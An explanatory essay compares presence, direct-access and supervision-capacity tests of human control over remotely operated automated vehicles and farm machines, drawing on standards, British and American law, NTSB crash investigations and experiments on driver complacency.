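# What counts as human control over a remotely operated AI system: presence, direct access and the ability to supervise

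## Who does what when an AI system is operated from a distance

When an AI system is operated remotely, software runs a machine or carries out a task by itself most of the time, while people elsewhere watch it, answer its requests or take over. Robotaxis, driverless trucks and some drones, ships and farm machines work this way. So do software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers by taking a series of actions on their own. Rules on oversight, responsibility for harm and loss of control all depend in part on whether a human was in control of the system. It is not obvious what being in control means when the only human is hundreds or thousands of miles away. Most of the definitions, law and data so far come from road vehicles.

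A robotaxi with one passenger and nobody in the driver's seat turns into a street where a road crew has closed the lane without notice. The car stops and sends a request over the mobile network. A person in an operations centre, perhaps in another country, opens the car's camera feeds, sees a way round the cones and draws a path on the screen. The car's software compares the path with what its sensors detect, waits for a cyclist to pass, and drives on. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that supplies much of the industry's vocabulary for automated driving, includes a nearly identical example.

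Before the roadworks, the software controlled all the steering and braking, and possibly no human was watching. During the wait, the software still held the brakes but could not continue. Once the path arrived, a human had decided where the car would go, but the software controlled when it moved and how fast, and could have rejected the path. If the path had failed too, someone would have had to move the car, either from the operations centre, if the company allows that, or on the spot. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident that ended with a local police officer getting into a Waymo robotaxi and driving it out of the way. The officer was clearly in control of the car at that point, but who controlled it in the minutes before is disputed.

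### From the sensors to the workstation and back

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how information travels from a car to a remote operator and back. The car's cameras and laser scanners produce more data than a mobile link can easily carry, so onboard software encodes it for sending. The operator's workstation decodes the data and often reworks it, for instance by stitching several camera views into one. The operator looks, decides and uses an input device, which may be a mouse, a few buttons or a steering wheel. Software may rework that input too, for instance by joining a few clicked points into a continuous path. The input then travels back over the network, and a module in the car translates it into a form the driving software can use. The car also needs its own safeguards, such as a safe stop if the connection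 drops.

Latency is the delay the link adds before the distant person sees an event and before their command takes effect. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 miles an hour covers almost four metres in 250 milliseconds, so a person abroad sees it that far behind its true position. If the return trip is equally slow, the car moves almost another four metres before even an instant command reaches it. The two directions can differ, however. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a staff report on seven American companies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives Motional's latency as 300 milliseconds from the car to the person and 80 in the other direction. It gives May Mobility's usual range as 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500.

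These delays matter little when a stationary car is waiting for a person to answer a request. Waymo told the senator that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", most of which must be time the person spends reading and thinking. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told him that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers call the result a minimal-risk condition, meaning the safest state a system can reach by itself when it cannot continue, usually a stop in a safe place. Delays matter much more when a person is steering a moving car over the same link.

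### Driving, assisting and supervising

The usual distinction is between remote driving and remote assistance. Both terms rest on what J3016 calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. In remote driving, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs all or part of that task in real time. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information, advice or permission to a system that continues to do the driving. SAE International adds that assistance is "event-driven", meaning that something has to prompt it, and that choosing destinations or departure times does not count. In one of its examples, a car has stopped for an object in its lane, and the assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

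SAE defines a remote driver as anyone who can operate the vehicle without sitting where the wheel and pedals are, and oddly, the standard expressly includes people inside the car. Its example is an automated parking feature that works only while somebody holds down a button on the key fob. The person holding the button and looking out for dogs and pedestrians is a remote driver whether standing on the pavement or sitting in the back seat. Other bodies use "remote" in its everyday sense of away from the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards organisation, limits remote driving to people beyond line of sight of the vehicle.

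These vocabularies classify the third activity, remote supervision, differently. A remote supervisor watches a system from a distance and must intervene when necessary, even if the system does not ask for help. *Remote Operation of CAVs* (Lawson, 2021) uses the dictionary distinction between monitoring, which is observing, and supervising, which is observing and directing. The American vocabulary, J3016, also treats supervising as watching and responding, but uses the word only for the driver of a car with partial automation. It has no role for a person who watches a car whose software already performs the whole driving task. The British vocabulary, from BSI, counts watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving in itself, so it classes someone who watches a driverless car on a screen, with an emergency stop button, as a driver.

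Shi and colleagues propose to distinguish driving from assistance by where the vehicle's software processes the human's input. Driving software has three stages. In Sense it builds a picture of the surroundings, in Plan it chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and in Act it works the steering, throttle and brakes. The human is driving if their input goes to Act, and assisting if the car processes it only at Sense or Plan. The equipment the human uses does not matter under this proposal. For example, a car might stop for a shadow it cannot classify, and a remote person might use a steering wheel to "drive" straight over the shadow on a screen. If the software uses that input only to classify the shadow as "not an obstacle" and the car then drives itself, the person has only assisted.

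This is more precise than anything in the older definitions, but an inspector could not apply it by visiting the control room, because the answer depends on details of the software. Tesla's arrangement is easy to classify as remote driving. The company told the senator in its letter that its staff may take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and never exceeding 10. Waymo's is harder to classify. The company says no one can drive its cars remotely, yet it has built a tool with which specially trained staff could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. It says it has never used the tool outside training. An outsider cannot tell from that description whether the prompt would go to the planner or straight to the steering.

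Calling the remote person's role "assistance" can also make it sound safer than it is. When a remote assistant tells a car that an area is drivable although the car has detected an object there, the software may disregard the object and can no longer be relied on to avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues therefore hold that the assistant must watch continuously whenever the input takes the car outside the conditions its makers designed it for. The robotaxi at the roadworks could easily be in that position. Its software would still be driving, but only the person at the screen would be able to see that the path was wrong.

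European rules settle by definition whether a remote operator is driving. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) describes the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, under which the "remote intervention operator" of such a vehicle "shall not drive". French law lets this person switch the system on or off and order, change or interrupt a manoeuvre. The ministry considers the software to be doing all the driving even when the person's instruction overrides the software's choice. Many people, however, would say that someone whose instruction can stop a car is at least partly in control of it.

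### Six human roles

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, describes six roles for people in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. A person can fill each role on site or over a data link. Koopman uses these roles to replace the question "driver or assistant?", which Koopman thinks is the wrong one to ask.

| Role | What the person does | On site | Remote |
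|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering | Driver at the wheel | Driver at a wheel in a control room |
| Supervisor | Watches, notices trouble and intervenes unprompted | Driver of a car with automated lane-following | Person watching over a link, perhaps with only a stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan on request | Occupant who confirms a lane change | Agent who tells a robotaxi what colour a traffic light is |
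| Responder | Deals with open-ended trouble, such as a stuck or crashed vehicle | Crew that travels to the scene | Agent who works out how to free the car or talks to police |
| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take up another role | Crew waiting for a call | Pool of agents waiting for the next request |
| Maintainer | Keeps the equipment fit for use | Depot mechanic | Technician who diagnoses a fault over the link |

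Koopman uses "operator" to mean the person whose hands are on the controls. Rules often use the same word for the person or organisation answerable for running the system, who may never touch the controls.

Koopman's roles distinguish between cases that SAE J3016 groups together as remote assistance, such as the empty bag and the roadworks. For Koopman, the person who says that the bag is harmless is a decider, because the question has a definite answer. At the roadworks, the role depends on the request. If the car's software proposes a path and needs approval, the remote person is again a decider. If the software needs to be told what to do, the person is a responder, whose job is less structured and needs more skill.

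### Noticing a problem or waiting for a question

The most important distinction for control is between the supervisor and the decider. A supervisor has to notice when something is wrong. A decider must be ready to respond but does not have to keep watch, because the system has the task of detecting its own difficulty and sending a request. J3016 makes a similar distinction, with the example that a person can become aware of a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it.

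Waymo clearly assigns its staff the role of decider. They do not continuously monitor any car or group of cars, and could hardly do so with about 70 on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000.

For example, on 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, which Texas law forbids. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, which has not yet determined a probable cause.

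According to the industry, the agent was not in control. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, holds that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions", and Aurora's letter relies on the same guidance. Koopman responds that if the agent's reply could change what the car does, the agent has a narrow safety responsibility, and if it could not, there was no reason to ask for it.

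Waymo's partial answer is that its cars send requests even when the software could confidently proceed, most requests resolve themselves before an agent replies, and the software can reject advice. If so, a typical reply matters little. But this does not address the Austin incident, where the car had correctly stopped, then moved off after the agent's wrong reply. Markey's staff also saw the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

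The other weakness of the decider's role is that the system may not ask for help when it needs it. Unlike a wrong answer, a missing request leaves no record. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman said the danger is a vehicle that fails to call for help when it should and "is driving confused without realizing it". A supervisor is there to catch this, but if every human is a decider, nobody has that job.

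Job titles are a poor guide to a person's role. German law requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, but Shi and colleagues point out that this person generally need not watch the vehicle continuously and acts when it requests support. That makes the role closer to a decider's. They also allow for "proactive" remote assistance, in which an assistant who happens to be monitoring does a supervisor's work by spotting a defect and deactivating the system. One agent can also change roles quickly. The NTSB reported that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi telephoned 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, work that goes beyond answering yes-or-no prompts.

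### Three tests and three questions

Three tests of control compete to sort out these cases:

- Presence test: a person is in control only if they are in, on or beside the system.
- Direct access test: a person is in control if they can operate the system's own controls or issue commands it carries out, on site or over a link.
- Supervision capacity test: a person is in control if they can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time, wherever they are.

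The three tests give different results at the roadworks. The distant person fails the presence test. The passenger does not pass it merely by being in the car, since presence is only a necessary condition. The distant person passes the direct access test if a path that the software may refuse still counts as a command. Under the supervision capacity test, nobody was in control before the request arrived, unless somebody was watching. After that, whether the distant person was in control depends on how well they could see the street and whether they kept looking once the car moved.

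Which result is right depends on the purpose of the question. A licensing authority has to judge in advance whether the oversight is sufficient for a whole fleet. A court has to decide who answers for harm that has already happened. Someone watching an incident unfold, who may have to shut a system down or report it, needs to know whether control has been lost. SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operator" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones, and there is no reason why "control" should have the same meaning for all three purposes.

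In the Austin incident, the questions of oversight, responsibility and loss of control have different answers. The oversight was arguably insufficient, since one mistaken word set the car moving past children boarding a bus. Responsibility might fall on the agent, the agent's employer or the company that designed the prompt, and a court could hold any of them responsible without first finding that the agent was "in control" of the car. Yet few people would say that control had been lost, because the car stopped, sent its question and acted on the reply.

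Using one definition of control for all three questions produces strange results. Defining it as continuous watching by a person may be sensible for a licence, but it would also mean that every robotaxi without a supervisor is out of control, even when it is driving well. If control requires only that somebody can send a command the car will carry out, a court could more easily hold the Austin agent to account, but a company could meet its oversight duty with a call centre whose staff never look at a car until it sends a request.

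## Control as physical presence

Under the presence test, only someone in, on or beside a system can be in control of it. This excludes everyone in an operations centre, but it does not establish which of the people present is in control. A passenger asleep on the back seat of a car is present, but no one would call that person the driver. Laws that use the test therefore nearly always add another requirement, usually that the person be within reach of the controls.

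### Presence in law

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a role called the user-in-charge, which Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines as an individual who is "in, and in position to exercise control of" a vehicle while its authorised self-driving feature is engaged, "but is not controlling it". The Act separates being able to take control from having it. A user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, for instance if it speeds. This protection can end if the car issues a demand to take over and the time allowed runs out. It never covers the person's own condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge can still be prosecuted for being drunk.

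Someone can also remain a car's driver in law when they are no longer in a position to control it. If the user-in-charge moves to the back seat to sleep while the car is driving itself, they keep the role's legal duties until somebody else takes over the role, somebody takes control of the car or the feature is disengaged. Parliament presumably did not want people to escape their duties by changing seats.

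Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows cars with nobody at the controls. Using a vehicle on a road when no individual is controlling it or in a position to do so is an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The offence does not apply if the vehicle has an authorised "no-user-in-charge" feature engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that such a vehicle could carry only freight or passengers, or travel empty. A company can therefore substitute licensed oversight for physical presence. The government expects the scheme to operate from late 2027.

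American drink-driving law has a much older version of the test. Many states punish being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk, even if it never moves. Florida's standard jury instructions require that the defendant was physically in or on the vehicle and capable of operating it, whether or not they were doing so. Courts disagree about how much capability is enough. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court overturned the conviction of a man found asleep in the driver's seat of a parked vehicle with the engine off, because it did not think the legislature meant to punish people for using a car as shelter. In *State v. Fleck* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court was stricter and upheld the conviction of a man found asleep at the wheel with the keys in the centre console, although the car did not start when police later tried it.

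These courts consider whether a person could set a car in motion, as well as where the person was. That low threshold makes sense for stopping drunk people before they drive. It would make little sense as a standard for oversight, because a person can meet it while unable to supervise anything, as the man in the Minnesota case did.

California's rule for farm machinery comes closest to a pure presence test. Hampton, writing for the California Farm Bureau, quotes the 1977 workplace safety regulation as requiring that self-propelled equipment in motion under its own power "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may stand elsewhere on the machine if the controls for starting, stopping and changing speed are within reach. A narrow exception for slow machines that follow a furrow allows the operator to be beside the machine instead of on it, but the operator must stay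 close to the controls and have a good view of the machine's path and any workers nearby.

Attempts to change the rule have so far failed. Monarch Tractor, which makes tractors that can run without a driver, petitioned the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow them under certain safety conditions. Precision Farming Dealer, a trade magazine, reported that the board refused by four votes to three, while the company continued gathering data under a temporary experimental permit. According to Agri-Pulse, an agricultural news service, state staff later set out four options, ranging from allowing only small, slow robots to approving each machine before deployment. Farm groups thought the plan too restrictive. Coryell reported in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* (August 2026) that the state code still required human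 direction of vineyard machines. The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026.

Tim Bucher, who runs the farm-automation company Agtonomy, told the Cal-OSHA Reporter that the AI now drives and decides as well as a human and "should be considered an operator". Under that definition, the rule would be easy to meet because the software is always on board, but the rule would no longer require a human at all.

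The most recent attempt to apply the presence test to robotaxis came from Minneapolis, where city council members proposed an ordinance called Workers Drive Minneapolis in September 2026. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* reported that it would require a licensed driver to be within immediate reach of the controls at all times. The council passed the ordinance by seven votes to six on 1 October, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reported that an override vote failed on 15 October. The vote was seven to five in favor, but an override needed nine votes, so the ordinance is not law.

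FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* gives the ordinance's requirement as "immediate access to 'steering, braking, and acceleration'". This is the direct access test with the added requirement that the person sit in the vehicle. The ordinance called the person a safety monitor, which implies watching, but access to the pedals is much easier to write into a licence than attention to the road. The British, Floridian and farm rules also leave attention out of their definitions.

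Rules for testing unfinished software tend to require more than physical presence. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a test driver to be able to take over the driving immediately whenever necessary for safety. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), a report by the British transport research company TRL, cites BSI's definition of a safety driver. This person sits in the vehicle with access to its controls, pays attention to the surroundings, identifies risks, notices when the vehicle behaves unexpectedly and can take over all of the driving.

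### What being there adds

The case for insisting on presence has four premises:

- A person on site perceives more than a distant person does.
- A person on site can act without a data link.
- A person on site shares the danger, and so has a reason to be careful.
- A person on site can help after a crash.

Each of these is at least partly true, but they support different rules, and none shows that a person who is present is in control.

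The claim about perception is well supported. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 17 stakeholders, use the term "embodiment" for what people sense inside a vehicle through sight, hearing, touch and balance. A remote workstation can weaken or remove any of these sensations. A driver feels a tyre lose grip or a wheel hit a kerb, while a remote operator may have to infer both from an image. The researchers also warn that moving images on a screen can make remote operators sick, and that bad weather can obscure a camera's view.

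Remote pilots lack some of the sensory cues that can reveal a failure. In April 2006, a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB found that the pilot had switched to a second console after the first one froze, without matching the lever positions, and one lever was set to cut off the fuel. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not work out why, whereas someone in a cockpit would have heard and felt the engine stop.

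Distance also slows operators down, even when they eventually see enough. In *Where Am I?*, Yanco and Drury (2004) studied people who drove search-and-rescue robots through a mock disaster site using video and sensor displays. On average, the operators spent about 30% of their time solely trying to work out where the robot was and what was around it. Those were early robots in rubble, with much poorer cameras than a robotaxi has, so the figure should not be applied to roads. But a remote assistant who receives a request faces the same underlying problem, because they have not seen the last few minutes of the trip.

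However, a driver's seat has blind spots, and human eyes do poorly in the dark, while a robotaxi's cameras cover every side and its laser scanners do not need daylight. A remote person may therefore have views that nobody in the car has. A good view also does not guarantee good judgement. In the Austin incident, the remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. A person in the driver's seat might well have known better, but five other vehicles passed the same bus, and their drivers presumably had a clear view of it.

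The point about the data link is harder to answer. If the link fails, a remote operator can do nothing, however skilled or attentive, while a person at a working brake pedal can still brake. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues list three basic requirements for remote operation, which are a connection, enough awareness of the environment and enough control over the vehicle. A person at the vehicle's own controls needs only the last two. Companies reply that a car that loses its connection will bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. That covers many failures, but it relies on the software when no remote operator can correct it, so if the software has misread the scene, only someone on the spot can help.

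However, a person in the vehicle can do without the link only if they can reach controls that override the software.

A driver who shares the danger of a collision has a motive to avoid it that a call-centre worker in another state does not have. But people still drive drunk and look at their phones despite the danger to themselves. The danger is also unevenly shared. A person in a car is at great risk in a collision with a lorry, but the car protects them in a collision with a pedestrian.

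On farms, the shared danger is an argument against requiring operators to be present. California requires an operator on the tractor, which may crush that person if it rolls over. Coryell describes machines that can treat organic vines for disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of sprays, but a rule written to protect workers limits how growers can use these machines. Employers can use training, pay and discipline to encourage a machine's overseer to be careful, without putting that person in danger.

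Help after a crash is the least disputed benefit of physical presence. A person at the scene can pull someone out of a burning car, stop bleeding or push the vehicle off the road. A distant person can do little more than call the emergency services, as Waymo's agent did after the collision with a child in Santa Monica. Jalopnik quotes a rideshare driver, Abdullahi Abshair, who said that he had helped drunk passengers home and carried groceries for elderly ones. Passengers may value this kind of help, but it is not control over how the car drives, since a passer-by can give first aid after a crash without having had any control over the car.

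A regulator can secure some of this help without putting anyone in the car. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the state's new requirements for dealing with emergency crews include a two-way voice link that someone must answer within 30 seconds and access to a manual override. The rules also require manufacturers to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to operate commercially. California therefore requires a person on board only for the first stage of testing, whereas the presence test would require one permanently.

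### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel with working pedals and did not need a data link to control the car. The driver met every condition in the Minneapolis ordinance about the operator's location and controls.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The car was travelling at just over 40 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, roughly 100 metres away and 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it lost track of where she had been heading. It never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians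 outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever its software was driving, and relied on the driver to react instead.

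She was looking down towards her phone for most of those seconds and looked up about one second before the car struck Herzberg. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Tempe's police calculated that such a driver could have stopped about 13 metres before reaching Herzberg.

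The safety driver, who had the best access to the scene, therefore perceived less of it than the software did. The premise that people on site perceive more assumes that they are looking. Being on site also meant that she could brake without a data link, but this did not help because she did not know there was anything to brake for.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. The company had cut the staff in each car from two to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers. British trials at the time of Kalaiyarasan and colleagues' report typically still put two people in each test vehicle, a safety driver to watch the road and a test assistant to help, for example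 by reading the displays.

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She could be held criminally liable because she was in the seat and had a duty to watch, but that duty does not establish that she was actually in control.

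### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Experiments suggest that anybody would have found the Tempe driver's situation difficult. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, a feature that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Over more than 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They quickly learned to respond before a warning escalated, but many kept doing other things between warnings, so the warnings affected what they did with their hands more reliably than their attention.

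Even drivers who are watching the road can fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car followed another vehicle, which then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane. The automation did not react. The experimenters had told participants about the system's limits and reminded them to watch the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers who faced this test crashed while looking at the object. Many apparently expected the car to deal with it.

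This result is stronger evidence against the presence test than the Tempe crash. The drivers were in the driver's seat, had the controls in reach and were watching, yet 28% of them failed to intervene and crashed. They saw the obstacle, but after half an hour of faultless automated driving they had come to expect the car to deal with it. A test track may exaggerate the effect, since participants know that the experimenters will not let them come to serious harm. But the short exposure may understate it, since a robotaxi monitor might watch for months without needing to do anything.

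Neither experiment compares people in the car with people at a screen. Remote supervisors probably become complacent too, and with poorer information, so an average supervisor in the driver's seat may still do better than one elsewhere. But the experiments show that a person's presence in the seat does not prove that the car has a functioning supervisor.

### A passenger without a wheel and a monitor with one button

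In July 2026, US federal regulators allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox still needed state and local approval, and that a separate federal proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was pending. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the company had made safety promises without supporting data.

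A passenger in such a vehicle is fully present. They hear the noises, feel the bumps, share the danger and could help after a crash. But they cannot steer, and half the passengers face backwards. If presence alone gave control, this passenger would have it. A defender of the presence test must therefore say either that nobody controls the vehicle or that presence counts only when it comes with controls. The second answer seems right, but it means that control depends largely on having access to the controls.

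Vehicles like this, with no wheel or pedals, also weaken two of the four premises. An occupant who can't drive gains nothing from being independent of the data link. Helping at the scene is also harder. In the incident Axios described, a police officer could drive a Waymo robotaxi out of the way because it had a driver's seat. Emergency crews would need another way to move a vehicle without one, such as a tow truck, a special control unit or a remote operator, who would again depend on the data link.

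In the reverse case, a monitor is assigned to supervise but has few controls. Tesla's first robotaxi rides in Austin, in June 2025, had an employee in the front passenger seat. If such a monitor were alert and trained but had only a button to stop the car, they would not have met the Minneapolis requirement, which covers steering and acceleration as well as braking. They would probably not meet California's farm rule either, since it also requires controls for starting and changing speed.

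Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving", in the wording quoted by the law firm SHMA. The monitor is there to watch and intervene, so the car is arguably not driving itself while they are on duty. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues count someone inside the vehicle but outside the driver's seat as "remote", unless their controls are hard-wired to it. By that definition, a monitor sitting half a metre from the wheel with a wireless stop button is a remote operator.

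Whether this monitor is in control depends on whether stopping is the right response. In an empty field, a tractor that stops is nearly always safe, so a stop button gives the monitor most of the control they could need. On a motorway, a sudden stop in a live lane may cause the crash it was meant to prevent, and on a railway crossing, stopping could be the worst thing the car can do. In Tempe, stopping was the right response. A monitor in the passenger seat with one button and their eyes on the road would have had a better chance of saving Elaine Herzberg than the driver had with a full set of controls.

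### Protecting jobs

Supporters of the Minneapolis ordinance openly said it had a second purpose, protecting jobs. Robin Wonsley, one of its sponsors, said it was meant to protect public safety and save immigrant workers' jobs from automation, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Mass Transit's *There’s one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors* reports that she wanted to protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers in the city. The ordinance would have required companies to pay each monitor at least the minimum wage. Waymo called it a de facto ban, and Frey agreed.

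The requirement makes sense as a jobs policy. For a fleet the size of Waymo's, one monitor per car would put up to 3,000 people on duty in the cities where the cars run, instead of about 70 remote assistants. The jobs would exist and pay the same whether or not the monitors watched the road or prevented any crashes, so the number of jobs is not evidence about safety.

Opponents also sometimes mixed the two questions. At a public hearing, one speaker cited Waymo's figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, and the IIHS has also found that Waymo's cars crash less. But according to ABC News, the IIHS complained that most companies do not report how many miles their vehicles drive, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. More importantly, these figures compare robotaxis with ordinary human drivers. To judge the ordinance on safety, the council needed a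 comparison of robotaxis with and without a monitor in the seat, and nobody in the debate appears to have offered one.

In California, the industry has used the jobs argument against regulation, with farm groups quoted by Agri-Pulse warning that tight limits on autonomous machines could leave workers stuck in lower-paid and more dangerous jobs. That may also be true, but it has just as little to do with whether a person on a tractor controls it. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* reports that St. Paul, which neighbours Minneapolis, has ordered a study of the effects on rideshare drivers, people with disabilities and public safety before it writes any rules. Before the Minneapolis override failed, Wonsley said she would respond to a defeat with a new resolution centred on rideshare workers' jobs, which would at least let the Minneapolis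 council vote on that question separately.

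## Control as direct access to the controls

Under the direct access test, a person controls a system if they can operate its controls or give it commands that it carries out, either on site or remotely. Someone who steers a car from a desk in another city passes this test but fails the presence test. A passenger in Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, is present but lacks direct access.

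The direct-access test is practical for regulators because they can check whether an operator meets it. An inspector can sit at the workstation, turn the wheel and see whether the car turns. The test also works for systems that nobody can be inside. An engineer who can shut down the program running a software agent has access to its controls in much the same sense as a driver with a foot on the brake.

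But remote workers can have different amounts of access, from a wheel and pedals to only a stop button. A rule based on access must specify how much is enough. English courts have been answering a version of this question for decades in cases about people inside cars.

### How little makes a person a driver

The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023) is advice to the British government from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. It is not itself law. For its purposes a driver is an individual who does any of the following:

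- steers;
- brakes, releases a brake or accelerates;
- monitors the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" in the way it drives.

The Commission distinguishes the minimum a person must do for the law to treat them as a driver from what a driver must then do to stay within the law.

A person can count as driving in law while doing very little. In *Burgoyne v Phillips* (1983), a drunk man sat in the driving seat, released the parking brake and rolled about 30 feet. The steering was locked and the keys were not in the ignition. The court held that he was driving and convicted him of doing so under the influence of alcohol. In 2018, another man set his car's driver assistance to 40 miles an hour on a motorway and moved across to the passenger seat. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving, which meant accepting that he had been driving, and the court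 banned him for 18 months.

Access need not be exclusive either. In one case the Commission cites, the court found that the person in the driving seat and a passenger with both hands on the wheel were both driving. In another, a learner and an instructor were both drivers because the instructor had one hand on the wheel and the other on the parking brake. A remote driver and a safety driver in the car could presumably share the role in the same way.

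The law demands "a very great deal" of a driver, in the Commission's words. Drivers are responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, reporting accidents and children's seat belts, as well as for the driving itself. Strapping a toddler into a car seat does not make someone a driver, but a driver must make sure that it has been done properly. These duties can be hard on a remote driver, who may be unable to see that the tyres are bald or the van is overloaded.

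The man in the rolling car could not steer, and the man on the motorway had moved away from the pedals. The law called them drivers so that they could be punished for not being in proper control. Access is a fairly good test of who ought to be in control, which makes it useful for assigning responsibility, but a little access does not mean that the person actually is in control.

A significant minority of respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted a higher threshold, under which only someone who performs the whole driving task would be a driver. Developers argued that releasing a stuck car's brakes should not count as driving. The Commission replied that the higher threshold would leave a gap. Suppose software steers a car and a remote worker brakes for hazards. The car is not driving itself, because it is not safe without the worker. If the worker is not a driver either, nobody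 is legally responsible for the driving. This reasoning seems right up to a point, but it awkwardly makes a worker who controls only the brake answerable for the steering too.

### People who only watch

The Law Commission counts someone in a control centre as a driver if they watch the road in order to intervene at once, even before they touch the controls. Their failure to intervene might amount to careless or dangerous driving. It does not count people who watch for reasons that have little to do with driving, such as planning routes or looking after passengers.

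An earlier draft of the definition required the watcher to be ready to intervene by steering, braking or accelerating. Oxbotica, a company that develops self-driving software, objected with the example of a remote worker who flags obstacles that a car's sensors have missed but has no driving controls. The car is not self-driving because it depends on the worker, but it also has no driver, since the worker cannot steer or brake. The Commission's earlier recommendations would have banned such a car even though it might be safe.

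The Commission accepted the point and widened the definition. The intervention can now be any input that causes the vehicle to change speed or direction, so the worker who flags obstacles is a driver. One can still call this access if the car reliably brakes for whatever the worker flags. But the worker is a driver mainly because they have a duty to notice things, and an inspector who tested the equipment would not find out whether the worker was noticing them.

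### Where advice becomes control

The Commission does not treat remote assistants as drivers, because the software makes its own decision about a safe path. Similarly, a driving instructor who only talks is not driving, and neither is someone on foot who waves a lorry back into a loading bay. In its consultation response, the Academy of Robotics said that a remotely driven vehicle always follows the path it receives, whereas the software evaluates any advice it is given.

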